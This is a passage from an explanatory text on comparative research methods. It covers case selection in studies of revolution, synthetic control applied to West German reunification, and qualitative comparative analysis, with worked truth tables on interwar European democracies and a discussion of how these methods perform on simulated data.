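Seven defeats led to no revolution, two revolutions (in Mexico and Nicaragua) came without a defeat, and only Bolivia in 1952 fits Skocpol's claim. The seven defeats are strong evidence that foreign threat does not always bring revolution, even where the other conditions hold. The two revolutions without a defeat are weaker evidence against the claim. Geddes acknowledged that both countries may have been under enough pressure to meet Skocpol's criterion without losing a war. But she argued that any definition loose enough to include them would also add dozens of years in which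 a country was threatened but had no revolution.

Sekhon used the same table to ask whether revolution was more *likely* after a defeat. Revolution followed one defeat in eight. Geddes had not counted "all other periods", so for comparison Sekhon took the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table and divided their 684 years of independence into about 34 periods of 20 years. Adding the two revolutions that came without a defeat gives a rate of 2/(34.2 + 2), or about 1 in 18. Including the quiet periods of all nine countries lowered the rate to about 1 in 34.

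So the figures that refute a deterministic link are compatible with a probabilistic one, in which defeat makes revolution roughly two to four times as likely. But the evidence is thin. Sekhon calculated a probability of about 94% that the rate really is higher after a defeat, but the calculation treats the periods as independent, and Bolivia alone accounts for four of the eight defeats. If the Bolivian revolution had come four years later, it would have fallen outside the 20-year limit and the rate after a defeat would have been zero.

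Even a much larger difference would not prove that defeat causes revolution. Sekhon suggests that weak states may both attract attackers and be easier to overthrow, in which case defeated countries would have more revolutions even if defeat had no effect. The seven defeats without a revolution also don't prove that defeat played no part in the Bolivian revolution of 1952, which might not have happened without the lost war.

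Skocpol's defenders can also say that the test used the wrong countries. Collier and Mahoney (1996) point out in *Insights and Pitfalls* that none of the nine fits the limits she had set on her theory, which excluded former colonies, and that she had ruled out Mexico and Bolivia by name. Sekhon sides with Geddes here because he sees no clear reason for the theory to stop at those limits.

### When positive cases are enough

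If the claim is only that a condition is necessary, selecting cases by their outcome makes sense, because only a case with the outcome can contradict the claim. Douglas Dion argued in 1998 that Skocpol was making only this kind of claim. On his reading, she was right to begin with revolutions, and the seven defeats without a revolution don't count against her. The two revolutions without a defeat still would, but Dion thought that neither should be classified as a revolution.

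In 2000, Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz proposed a test for necessary conditions that allows for errors in the records, so one apparent exception need not refute the claim that a condition is necessary. Sekhon objects that if we allow for such errors, we can't check whether the underlying relation is deterministic, so we may as well work with probabilities from the start.

When every positive case has a condition, how much we learn from this depends on how common the condition is elsewhere. Suppose a researcher finds it in all five revolutions examined. If half of all countries have the condition, it would appear in all five by chance only 1 time in 32. If nine countries in ten have it, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Having an army, for example, may well be necessary for some kinds of revolution, but it is a *trivial* necessary condition because nearly every country has an army, whether or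 not it had a revolution.

To find out how common a condition is, the researcher must also look at countries where the outcome did not occur. Cases where it did occur can refute the claim that the condition is necessary, but they can't by themselves show that the condition is worth knowing about. Jason Seawright argued in 2002 that all four cells of Geddes's table are relevant to whether foreign threat is necessary for revolution, including the large cell of countries that had neither threat nor revolution.

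### Which negative cases count

That fourth cell is easy to fill with almost anything. Sekhon's two rates, 1 in 18 and 1 in 34, differ only in how many quiet periods he put there. The shopkeepers could go badly wrong in the same way. In one version of their survey, shops closed in 10% of towns with or without a supermarket. Suppose they added 90 villages that have never had a supermarket or any other shop. No shops closed in these villages, so the rate for places without a supermarket would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and supermarkets would appear to multiply the risk by ten.

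*The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz 2004) advises researchers to use a negative case only if the outcome was possible there. The villages fail this test because they had no shops to lose. The test is harder to apply to revolutions. To decide whether Honduras could have had a social revolution in 1850, a researcher needs a theory of what makes revolutions possible, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to provide. If the theory is probabilistic, nearly every country has some chance of a revolution, and the researcher has to decide what chance is too small to count.

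Researchers can also exclude too many cases. Someone who compares revolutions only with countries that nearly had one may learn what triggered the revolutions, but will miss whatever brought all of these countries close to revolution.

### Two different errors

Collier and Mahoney thought that Geddes, like King, Keohane and Verba, had confused two problems. One arises when every case has the same outcome, as in the shopkeepers' ten towns, so there is nothing to compare it with. The other is *selection bias* in the statistician's sense, which arises when the cases vary in outcome but the study leaves out part of the full range. This usually makes a cause look weaker than it is.

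They illustrated this with invented figures for a study of whether regional governments perform better where citizens take more part in public life. Across all the governments, each extra point of civic involvement went with 0.77 extra points of performance. Among only those that scored at least 120 on performance, the figure fell to 0.18. A government with little civic involvement could reach 120 only if something else, such as a rich economy, had raised its score. In the smaller group, low involvement therefore tends to go with other advantages, which hide the effect of involvement.

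Geddes's results on labour went the opposite way, since repression and growth were more closely related among the fast-growing East Asian countries than in the wider sample. Collier and Mahoney therefore doubted that selection bias was the explanation. They noted that when Geddes narrowed the wider sample to more advanced economies, she appeared to have dropped Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, three of her seven East Asian cases. They also questioned her scoring of Chile and Argentina as repressive countries with slow growth. In their view, powerful labour movements had helped bring on economic crises there, and the repression came afterwards. They thought that if both problems were corrected, repression and growth would go together in the wider sample too.

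Close study of extreme cases can also mislead. A researcher who spends years on the world's most successful economies will probably discover the unusual circumstances that made them so successful, but may then overrate how much those circumstances matter elsewhere. Collier and Mahoney add that within-case evidence can improve the explanation of each case but doesn't solve this problem, because it can't make the cases typical.

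They still defended studies that look only at positive cases. Such studies can eliminate some proposed causes, and when little is known about an outcome, a thorough study of one or two instances may be worth more than a shallow comparison of many. Geddes also thought these studies ideal for suggesting explanations, though not for testing them. The disagreement is mostly about how much to trust an explanation before anyone has checked it against cases where the outcome did not occur.

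### How scholars of revolution chose their cases

In *The Comparative Method in Practice* (2017), Beck examined all 148 comparative studies of revolution that he could find from 1970 to 2009. Only 65 of them explained why they had chosen their cases. Many of the 65 gave several reasons, including these:

| Reason for choosing the cases | Studies |
|---|---|
| They were revolutions of a similar type | 32 |
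| They came from the same period | 25 |
| They varied in the outcome or the proposed causes | 21 |
| They were historically important | 15 |
| They included negative or counterfactual cases | 9 |
| Data were available, or the author was interested in them | 9 |
| The author sampled from a larger set | 3 |

Beck counted only the reasons that authors stated, so more than nine studies may have included countries without a revolution. But more than half of the studies give no reason for their choice of cases, so readers can't easily tell whether the author picked the revolutions that suited the argument. Two decades of criticism had little visible effect. About half of the studies from the 1970s explained their choice, compared with less than 40% of those from the 2000s, although the difference could be due to chance.

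### Building the missing case

Sometimes no good comparison case exists. To learn what reunification did to the West German economy, we would need a country just like West Germany that did not reunify in 1990. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, constructed a substitute by averaging data from other rich countries. They presented the method as an extension of Mill's method of difference.

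In a *synthetic control*, each comparison country *j* gets a weight wⱼ. No weight can be negative, and together they add up to 1. The estimated effect of reunification in year *t* is then

West German incomeₜ − Σ wⱼ × (income of country j)ₜ

A computer chooses the weights so that the average matches West Germany as closely as possible before 1990. It compares the two on income per head, inflation, trade, industry, schooling and investment, and gives the most importance to whatever best predicts income. If the two stay close for decades before 1990, they are probably also alike in ways that nobody measured.

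In the version published in 2015, the synthetic West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands, and the other eleven countries had no weight. The same authors' *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (2025) compares the two economies in the 1980s. Income per head was $15,809 in West Germany and $15,802 in the synthetic version. Trade was also close, at 56.8 and 56.9, while the average for all sixteen countries was 35.3. The match on inflation was worse (2.6% against 3.5%), because West Germany had the lowest inflation of any country in the study.

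The two income series moved together from 1960 until shortly after reunification, and diverged from 1992. In the 2011 draft, the synthetic West Germany was about 11% richer than the real one by 2003, and the average loss over the whole period was 7% of 1990 income. The 7% figure is probably too high. Joseph Francis, who re-ran the analysis, later pointed out that the incomes were labelled as 2002 dollars but were in current dollars, so inflation had enlarged the gap in the later years. An *Erratum* (2025) confirmed the mislabelling. Correcting for inflation hardly changed the weights.

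To check that the gap was not an accident of the method, they pretended that reunification had happened in 1970 or 1980, and found no gap after either date. They also pretended that it had happened in each of the other countries. Of the seventeen countries, West Germany had the largest gap after 1990 relative to the method's error for that country before 1990. If reunification had no effect, West Germany would still have had a one in seventeen chance, or about 6%, of ranking first.

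The researchers still had to decide which countries the computer could choose from. They left out Finland and Sweden, which had severe financial crises in the early 1990s, and Ireland, which boomed. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that leaving out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which is a form of selecting on the outcome, may exaggerate the harm done by reunification. Abadie and colleagues had reported in the draft that the three countries would have had zero weight anyway, so leaving them out didn't affect the average. But it could have affected the comparison with other countries, because Finland or Sweden might have shown a gap as large as West Germany's without reunification.

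The method also needs much more data than most historical comparisons have. The outcome has to be a quantity that every country measured in the same way for many years before the event, and this study had thirty years of income figures. A revolution has no such record, because the outcome is "no" in every year until it happens. The comparison countries must also respond to the same economic forces, and the event must not affect them. Finally, the case of interest can't be more extreme than all the others. Switzerland was the richest country in the sample for most of the years before 1990, so no average of the other countries could reproduce its income.

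## Qualitative comparative analysis of combinations of causes

Synthetic control is used to study one country with decades of figures, but scholars of revolution or democracy more often have ten to fifty countries, a yes-or-no outcome, and a suspicion that several different combinations of conditions can produce it. The American sociologist Charles Ragin designed *qualitative comparative analysis* (QCA) for this situation in *The Comparative Method* (1987) and extended it in *Fuzzy-Set Social Science* (2000) and *Redesigning Social Inquiry* (2008).

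QCA looks for combinations of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome, rather than for one condition that all the positive cases share. It may find several such combinations. The method therefore allows for plurality of causes and interaction, which cause so much trouble for Mill's methods. In Ragin's notation, a capital letter means that a condition is present and a small letter means that it is absent. Letters written together mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". So AB + cD → Y means that A with B is sufficient for the outcome Y, and so is D without C. Mackie's formula for the causes of an event has the same form.

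The central step is to simplify the combinations. If cases with ABC and cases with ABc, where C is absent, both have the outcome, C makes no difference when A and B are present, and the two combinations shorten to AB. Rohlfing (2015), in *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, calls this the one-difference rule. It reverses the method of difference by dropping a condition whose absence leaves the outcome unchanged. The rule removes C only where A and B are present, whereas the method of agreement would discard C altogether.

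### Which democracies survived between the wars

Of eighteen European democracies that existed after the First World War, eight survived until the Second and ten broke down. Berg-Schlosser and De Meur (1994), in *Conditions of Democracy in Interwar Europe*, used Boolean methods to test the main explanations for survival and breakdown on sixteen states. In a 2009 textbook chapter, Benoît Rihoux and Gisèle De Meur used eighteen states to show how QCA works, starting from the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset's idea that democracy does best in countries that are wealthy, urban, literate and industrial.

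The researcher first chooses the conditions and a cut-off for each. Rihoux and De Meur counted a country as wealthy if its national product per head was at least $600, as urban if half its people lived in towns of 20,000 or more, as literate if three-quarters could read, and as industrial if 30% of the workforce was in industry. They then coded each country 1 or 0 on every condition and sorted the countries into a *truth table*, which has one row for each possible combination. Four conditions give 2⁴ = 16 rows. TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis briefing*, a guide from a British research centre on higher education, shows that only six of these rows contained any countries.

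| Countries | Wealthy | Urban | Literate | Industrial | Democracy survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Germany | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all but Germany |
| Sweden, France, Austria | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | all but Austria |
| Finland, Hungary, Poland, Estonia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | only Finland |
| Czechoslovakia | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Ireland | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Italy, Romania, Portugal, Spain, Greece | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

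The first three rows are *contradictory*, meaning that countries with the same conditions had different outcomes. They contain eleven of the eighteen countries, so Lipset's four conditions don't explain which democracies survived. Researchers can respond by checking the coding, moving a cut-off, adding a condition, or dropping cases that don't belong in the comparison. They can also accept a row if nearly all of its cases have the same outcome.

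Rihoux and De Meur lowered the cut-off for wealth to $550, which reclassified Finland ($590) and Czechoslovakia ($586) as wealthy. The new cut-off was easier to defend because it fell in a gap between Czechoslovakia and Italy ($517). They also added a fifth condition, stable government, which a country met if it had fewer than ten cabinets in the period. Germany and Austria did not meet it, and no contradictions remained.

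| Countries | Wealthy (W) | Urban (U) | Literate (L) | Industrial (I) | Stable government (S) | Democracy survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| France, Sweden | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Finland, Ireland | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Germany | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Austria | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Estonia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
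| Hungary, Poland | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Italy, Romania | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Greece, Portugal, Spain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The table is now ready for minimisation. Belgium's row (WULIS) and France's (WuLIS) differ only in U, so they shorten to WLIS. France's row and Finland's (WuLiS) differ only in I, so they shorten to WuLS. The solution is

WLIS + WuLS → survival

In words, democracy survived in countries that were wealthy, literate and stably governed, and that were also either industrial or not urban. Nobody would propose that last requirement as a theory. It appears because every country that was wealthy, urban and stably governed was also industrial, so the data could not show whether industry mattered in such countries. With five conditions, the truth table has 32 rows. No country matches 23 of them, and the solution depends on what the researcher assumes about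 those rows.

Ragin's procedure treats the absence of the outcome as a separate question, because the causes of breakdown need not be the causes of survival turned upside down. The same steps applied to the last six rows give

wui + WLIs → breakdown

The first combination covers the eight countries that were poor, rural and without much industry. The second covers Germany and Austria, which met all of Lipset's conditions, except that Austria was not urbanized, but had frequent changes of cabinet. A study that looked for a single cause of breakdown would have had to choose between these two explanations or blur them. Literacy appears in the second combination only because every wealthy country in the sample was literate, and it would be a mistake to read it as a cause of dictatorship.

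The fifth condition, government stability, is the weak point. Rihoux and De Meur added it after the first table had failed, and it works because it separates Germany and Austria from the rest. Cabinets also fall more often when a democracy is already in trouble, so instability may be a symptom of breakdown as much as a cause. The result is also sensitive to small changes in coding. Austria had exactly ten cabinets, and with nine it would have shared a row with France and Sweden. France is coded as stable, although historians usually put the number of French cabinets between the wars at more than thirty. Recoding France as unstable would put it in Austria's row, and the contradiction would return.

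Recoding one country can change the result because the basic procedure makes no allowance for error. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, accepts QCA as a test of deterministic hypotheses when measurements contain no errors, but thinks very few fields have theories good enough for such a test.

### Fuzzy sets and calibration

The first cut-off put Finland ($590) in the same category as Portugal ($320) and in a different one from Ireland ($662). This kind of coding uses *crisp* sets, to which a case either belongs or doesn't. In 2000 Ragin introduced *fuzzy* sets, to which a case can belong by degrees, from 0 (fully out) through 0.5 (as much in as out) to 1 (fully in).

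The rules for combining conditions carry over to partial membership. A case's membership in "A and B" is the lower of its two scores, its membership in "A or B" is the higher, and its membership in "not A" is 1 minus its score for A. A country that scores 0.8 for wealthy and 0.3 for urban therefore scores 0.3 for "wealthy and urban", 0.8 for "wealthy or urban" and 0.7 for "wealthy and not urban". Unless one of its scores is exactly 0.5, each case has a membership above 0.5 in just one row of the truth table, and it counts towards that row.

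*Calibration* turns raw figures into membership scores. The researcher picks three anchors: the value at which a case is fully in the set, the value at which it is fully out, and the crossover at 0.5. Ragin (2006), in *Set Relations in Social Research*, insists that the anchors should come from theory and knowledge of the cases, not from the highest and lowest values in the data. For example, the richest country in a sample of poor countries should not count as fully in the set of rich countries.

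Perfect sufficiency is rare in real data, so Ragin uses two measures of how close a combination comes. For a condition (or combination) with scores x and an outcome with scores y,

consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

coverage = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

*Consistency* measures the extent to which cases with the condition also have the outcome. With crisp sets it is a proportion, so if 17 of 20 countries with the condition have the outcome, consistency is 0.85. With fuzzy sets it is 1 when no case scores higher on the condition than on the outcome, and large excesses lower it more than small ones. *Coverage* measures how much of the outcome the condition accounts for.

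An example with four invented countries shows how the measures work and how much the results depend on calibration. A country's membership in the set of wealthy countries rises in a straight line from zero, becoming full at $1,000 per head in the first version and at $600 in the second.

| Country | Income per head | Democracy survived (y) | Wealthy, full at $1,000 (x) | Lower of x and y | Wealthy, full at $600 (x) | Lower of x and y |
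|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | $900 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| K | $700 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| L | $400 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| M | $200 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

With the first calibration, consistency is 2.0/2.2 = 0.91 and coverage is 2.0/2.4 = 0.83. With the second, consistency is 2.4/3.0 = 0.80 and coverage is 2.4/2.4 = 1. If the researcher requires a consistency of at least 0.85, wealth counts as sufficient for survival only with the first calibration.

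A condition is necessary when no case scores higher on the outcome than on the condition, and the formula for the consistency of a necessary condition is the same as the formula for coverage. In the second version, wealth is therefore a perfectly consistent necessary condition. The income data are the same in both versions, but the finding has changed from wealth being sufficient for democracy to wealth being necessary for it. Rohlfing recommends rerunning the analysis with every threshold that seems equally defensible and checking whether the solution survives.

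### What the two measures leave open

Ragin thinks it becomes hard to maintain that a condition is even roughly sufficient when its consistency is below about 0.75. But he points out that a finding based on three countries out of three, with a consistency of 1, should persuade us less than one based on 17 out of 20, because three cases can easily agree by chance.

Coverage measures how much of the outcome a combination accounts for. Low coverage does not count against sufficiency, since other combinations may produce the remaining cases. Ragin's example is the claim that democracies do not fight each other. Many other pairs of countries are also at peace, so the correlation between democracy and peace is weak, but these pairs are not evidence against the claim. In one of his invented tables, 96% of highly educated people avoid poverty, and they make up a third of everyone who avoids it. In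 another, 97% of highly educated people avoid poverty, but they make up only 3% of everyone who does, because hardly anyone is highly educated. Education looks about equally reliable in both tables, but in the second it can't be how most people avoid poverty.

Combinations can also overlap. In American survey data on young white men, Ragin found two routes out of poverty. A college education covered 43% of the outcome, and high test scores together with high parental income covered 20%. Together the two routes covered 46%, so the second added less than four percentage points to the first.

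Fuzzy scores can also make a condition look sufficient for both an outcome and its absence. If every country scores 0.2 or less on the condition and between 0.3 and 0.7 on the outcome, each country's score on the condition is lower than its scores for the outcome and for the outcome's absence. By the formula, the condition is then perfectly sufficient for both. Ragin warns against such skewed scores and adds that consistency is only one piece of evidence, which a researcher has to combine with theory and knowledge of the cases before claiming a cause.

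### Patterns in random data

Because a truth table covers many combinations of conditions, some can look sufficient by chance. Suppose that half of all cases have the outcome, that the conditions are unrelated to it, and that eight combinations contain two cases each. The chance that both cases in a given combination have the outcome is 1 in 4, so the chance that at least one of the eight looks perfectly sufficient is 1 − (3/4)⁸, or 90%. With four cases in each combination, it is still 1 − (15/16)⁸, or 40%.

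Lieberson, who had used the example of drunk drivers to criticize Mill's methods, made this complaint about QCA in 2004 and proposed a test. The researcher would randomly shuffle the values in a real data set and see whether QCA still returned a solution. Ragin and Rihoux replied that the ordinary safeguards would filter out random patterns. These include a high threshold for consistency and a minimum number of cases per combination, which excludes combinations seen only once or twice.

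Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested the reply with about 2.5 million runs on random data. They varied the number of cases from 10 to 60, the number of conditions, how common the outcome was, and both safeguards. Each extra case in the required minimum roughly halved the odds of a false result. Raising the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the predicted chance of a false result from about 50% to 20% when a tenth of the cases had the outcome. It did not help when nine-tenths had the outcome, because almost any combination then looks consistent.

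Gibson and Vann also tested QCA on a realistic case, the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held in Florida in 2009 and 2010. Nineteen of the state's 67 counties had at least one rally. They coded five conditions, among them a Republican majority and a high share of college graduates, and used a consistency threshold of 0.85 and a minimum of one case. QCA returned three combinations, each with a perfect consistency of 1, which together covered 47% of the counties with rallies. They then generated 2,000 random data sets with the same number of counties and proportion of ones in each column. QCA also found a solution in about 94% of these.

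Only one combination remained when the thresholds were raised to three cases and a consistency of 0.9. It described counties without a Republican majority that had many graduates, a large Black population, low unemployment and few evangelicals, and it covered six of the nineteen counties. Only 6% of random data sets now gave any result.

In *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Braumoeller (2015) devised a permutation test, which compares the observed fit with the fit after many random reshufflings of the data. The test also corrects for the number of combinations examined. Without a correction, someone who checks 32 independent combinations, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has an 81% chance of getting at least one false positive. Braumoeller applied the test to a published study of why some Arab Spring protest movements succeeded, and concluded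 that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

Lucas and Szatrowski (2014), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, argued that QCA gives wrong answers even when the data contain real causal relationships. They simulated several data sets in which they had set the causes themselves. Only three of 70 solutions identified the causes correctly, and they concluded that researchers should abandon the method.

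Ragin objected that QCA is a method for people who know their cases, and that nobody can know cases a computer has made up. A researcher who studied real countries would notice an irrelevant condition and remove it. Olsen (2014), in *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions*, reran some of the analyses and got the same results, but argued that Lucas and Szatrowski had generated the data with random error instead of a mixture of necessary, sufficient and INUS conditions. Rohlfing also referred to a notorious mistake in Lucas and Szatrowski's first simulation.

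The point about the data is fair, but the appeal to case knowledge goes too far, because if such knowledge were enough to remove every irrelevant condition, researchers wouldn't need the truth table. Rohlfing defends simulation as a test of QCA, though he thinks single simulations like those of Lucas and Szatrowski can't show how it performs in general. In his example, a researcher looking for the causes of a party's change of position compares cases two at a time and makes exactly the deletions that the algorithm would have made.

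A simple version of Lieberson's test can be applied to the interwar study by keeping the nine occupied rows of the final table and assigning the eight survivals to the eighteen countries at random. Germany, Austria and Estonia each have a row to themselves, which is enough to make some combination look sufficient for survival in at least 85% of random assignments. Finding such a combination is therefore little evidence of a cause. But only about one assignment in 780 leaves the table without contradictions, as the real outcomes do, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the whole pattern. The one-in-780 figure assumes that the conditions and cut-offs were chosen in advance, but Rihoux and De Meur moved a cut-off and picked a fifth condition to remove contradictions. The figure therefore overstates the evidence, by an amount that depends on how many other changes they could have made with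 the same effect.

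## Combinations that history never produced

The interwar democracies filled only nine of the 32 rows in their truth table. Each of the other 23 rows is a *logical remainder*, a combination of conditions for which nobody has observed a case. Ragin calls this shortage of observed combinations *limited diversity*. The shortage grows quickly as researchers add conditions, because k yes-or-no conditions produce 2ᵏ combinations. Six conditions give 64 rows, so ten cases leave at least 54 of them empty.

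Collecting more cases can still leave some combinations unobserved. *Between Complexity and Parsimony* (Ragin and Sonnett, 2004) describes a data set of 758 people in which eight of the 32 possible combinations of five conditions had no cases, and 13 combinations accounted for almost 97% of the people.

### Why rows stay empty

Some combinations are impossible, so researchers don't need to predict their outcomes. The political scientists Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann give the example of a pregnant man, a combination that would have a row in any table that included both sex and pregnancy.

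Other rows are empty because some conditions tend to occur together. In Ragin and Sonnett's invented data on nineteen countries, no country has a strong left-wing party without strong unions. Glaesser (2022), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, suggests that in such a case the unions may have come first and helped to create the parties. A country could conceivably have a strong left-wing party without strong unions, but something would have to break the usual link, and that cause might also affect the outcome.

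A combination may also be possible but not have occurred yet. Town E in the bypass example is of this kind, since nothing prevents a larger town from having a supermarket.

Empty rows don't always matter. As Glaesser points out, someone who only wants to explain which interwar democracies survived will never have a new interwar democracy to explain. The empty rows become a problem when people apply the explanation to other periods.

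### Three solutions from the same four towns

The shopkeepers' four precedents show how much can depend on the empty rows. A stands for a supermarket, B for a population under 20,000 and C for parking charges. This example leaves out the railway station.

| Combination | Town | Most shops closed |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | Town A | yes |
| ABc | Town B | yes |
| aBC | Town C | no |
| abc | Town D | no |
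| AbC | Town E (target) | ? |
| Abc, aBc, abC | none | ? |

ABC and ABc differ only in C, so they shorten to AB. If the shopkeepers assume nothing about the empty rows, they have to stop there and conclude that shops close in small towns with a supermarket. This is the *conservative* solution, also called the complex solution. If they instead assume that shops would also close in AbC and Abc, these rows shorten to Ab. AB + Ab then shortens to A, so a supermarket is enough by itself to close shops. This is the *parsimonious* solution, which uses any empty row that makes the answer shorter, however implausible the assumption.

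An *intermediate* solution uses only the empty rows whose outcomes existing knowledge makes plausible. Ragin and Sonnett distinguish *easy* from *difficult* counterfactuals. In an easy one, the researcher takes a combination that already produces the outcome, adds a condition thought to favour it, and assumes the outcome would still occur. In a difficult one, the researcher removes a condition thought to favour the outcome and assumes the outcome would occur anyway.

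Shops in small towns have few customers to spare, so small size probably makes closure more likely. Dropping B is then a difficult counterfactual, and the intermediate solution is AB. But if the shopkeepers thought larger towns were more at risk, perhaps because shopping in the centre is less convenient there, dropping B would be an easy counterfactual and the intermediate solution would be A. The evidence is the same in both cases, but only A implies that Town E will lose its shops.

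Ragin and Sonnett apply the distinction to Olav Schram Stokke's study of ten attempts to shame countries that were breaking international fishing agreements. Five attempts succeeded. The ten cases covered eight of the 32 possible combinations of five conditions. The conservative solution listed three long combinations. The shorter, parsimonious solution was that shaming worked if changing course was not inconvenient for the country, or if the country both needed future deals and faced political damage at home.

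The agreement's scientific advisers also backed every successful attempt, but the parsimonious solution leaves this condition out. This requires assuming that shaming would have worked without their backing whenever compliance was convenient. No case tested that assumption, because the only observed combination without scientific backing also involved an inconvenient change. If we allow only easy counterfactuals, scientific backing stays in both routes to success.

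### Which solution names the causes?

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner, in *Parsimony and Causality*, argues that only the parsimonious solution can be read as a statement about causes. Suppose every country with a high national income, strong left parties and few foreign residents has a high level of education. Then every such country with a blond prime minister does too. The prime minister's hair color is part of a sufficient combination but makes no difference to education. In Mackie's theory, which QCA's users generally accept, a cause has to be a non-redundant part of such a combination, so researchers must remove every condition that the combination doesn't need to be sufficient.

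Baumgartner tested the solutions on an invented world with two rules. Education is high wherever the native share of the population or national income is high. Left parties are strong wherever the native share is high or unions are strong. These rules allow only eight of the sixteen combinations of the four conditions, and Baumgartner gave QCA perfect records of all eight. The conservative solution included unions and left parties, which have no effect on education in this world. The parsimonious solution was correct, but QCA produced it by assuming outcomes for six missing combinations, at least five of which the rules made impossible. Baumgartner regards this as a serious fault in QCA's procedure, though not in parsimony itself.

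Ragin and Sonnett prefer the intermediate solution because it resembles what a researcher who knew the cases would conclude. Schneider and Wagemann proposed extra rules for excluding untenable assumptions. One rule uses conditions that appear in every positive case. In the fishing study, a researcher who judged scientific backing necessary could not then assume success without it. Cooper and Glaesser (2016) objected to this procedure. The researcher can be certain that scientific backing is necessary only if the empty rows stay empty, but then uses its necessity to decide what would happen if they were filled.

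*Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency* (Baumgartner 2021) traces the dispute largely to two different aims. Some researchers want a list that contains only real causes, even if those causes are not enough to produce the outcome. Others want combinations that are enough to produce it, even if they include some conditions that make no difference.

In the shopkeepers' example, if supermarkets close shops only in small towns, the parsimonious answer, A, is a real cause but not enough on its own. If supermarkets close shops everywhere, the conservative answer, AB, wrongly implies that size matters, though every town that fits it will still lose its shops. A is the safer answer for deciding whether to blame the supermarket, but neither is safe for forecasting Town E, because the two answers differ on towns like it and there is no evidence about such towns.

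### Tests with known answers

Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem ran a larger set of tests in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* (2018). They generated data from causal structures they had chosen and checked what QCA recovered. The parsimonious solution passed, while the conservative and intermediate solutions failed. Baumgartner and Thiem urged researchers to stop using those two immediately, particularly in medicine and public health.

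Their standard of correctness explains much of the result. An incomplete answer counts as correct if all the causes it names are real, and when QCA returns several alternative answers, only one has to be correct. By this standard, A is correct whether or not supermarkets also need a small town, and AB is incorrect if they don't need one. The standard suits a search for causes, but an answer can meet it and still give the wrong forecast for a new combination.

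Glaesser's test on real data lets us check such forecasts. The data covered 149 German pupils who had started at a *Hauptschule*, the most basic type of secondary school, and the outcome was earning a higher qualification than that school's usual one. Four conditions gave sixteen rows, each containing at least one pupil. A row counted as positive if at least 80% of its pupils had achieved the outcome. Glaesser then treated the nine rows with fewer than ten pupils as empty and compared the three resulting solutions with the one from the full table.

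In the table below, a "higher recommendation" means the primary school recommended a more advanced school. An "educated parent" had at least the intermediate school qualification, and a "salaried parent" belonged to the higher-status salaried class. The last column shows how many of the nine hidden rows each solution classifies correctly. Any row that a solution does not cover is treated as negative.

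| Solution | Who moves up | Hidden rows correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Pupils with a higher recommendation and an educated parent, if they are girls without a salaried parent or boys with one | 8 |
| Intermediate | Pupils with a higher recommendation and an educated parent, if they are girls or have a salaried parent | 9 |
| Parsimonious | Anyone with a salaried parent, and girls with a higher recommendation | 2 |

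The intermediate solution was identical to the one from the full table. The parsimonious solution included only conditions that also appeared in the full solution, as Baumgartner would expect, but it generalised much too far. Its claim about salaried parents was based on a single visible row of 15 boys, 12 of whom had moved up. In the hidden rows, only 15 of the 31 pupils with a salaried parent had moved up.

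These scores need caution because eight of the nine hidden rows were negative, so a solution that predicted no new positives was bound to do well, and one of the rows contained a single pupil. The conservative solution also implies, oddly, that girls benefit from *not* having a salaried parent. The intermediate solution did best because Glaesser had sensibly assumed that salaried parents, educated parents and a higher recommendation would all help. When Glaesser assumed only that being a boy helped, the intermediate solution became the same as the conservative one.

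Baumgartner's 2021 tests took account of the second aim, finding combinations that are enough for the outcome. They used 1,000 randomly drawn causal structures with six factors, and varied how many combinations were missing from the data and how much error it contained. A combination counted as enough if it would always produce the outcome under ideal background conditions. The unsimplified rows of the truth table met this standard most often, closely followed by the conservative solution. The parsimonious solution was best at finding combinations that were enough and had no superfluous factors, but its success rate was modest.

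One of Baumgartner's examples shows how the parsimonious solution can go wrong. A city has electricity if its hydroelectric plant is running and that plant's power line is intact, or if the same is true of its nuclear plant. In a data set with some combinations missing and some records wrong, the parsimonious solution was that the city has power whenever the nuclear plant is running, or whenever the hydroelectric plant is running and the *nuclear* plant's line is broken. The data set contained none of the four combinations that would have refuted this.

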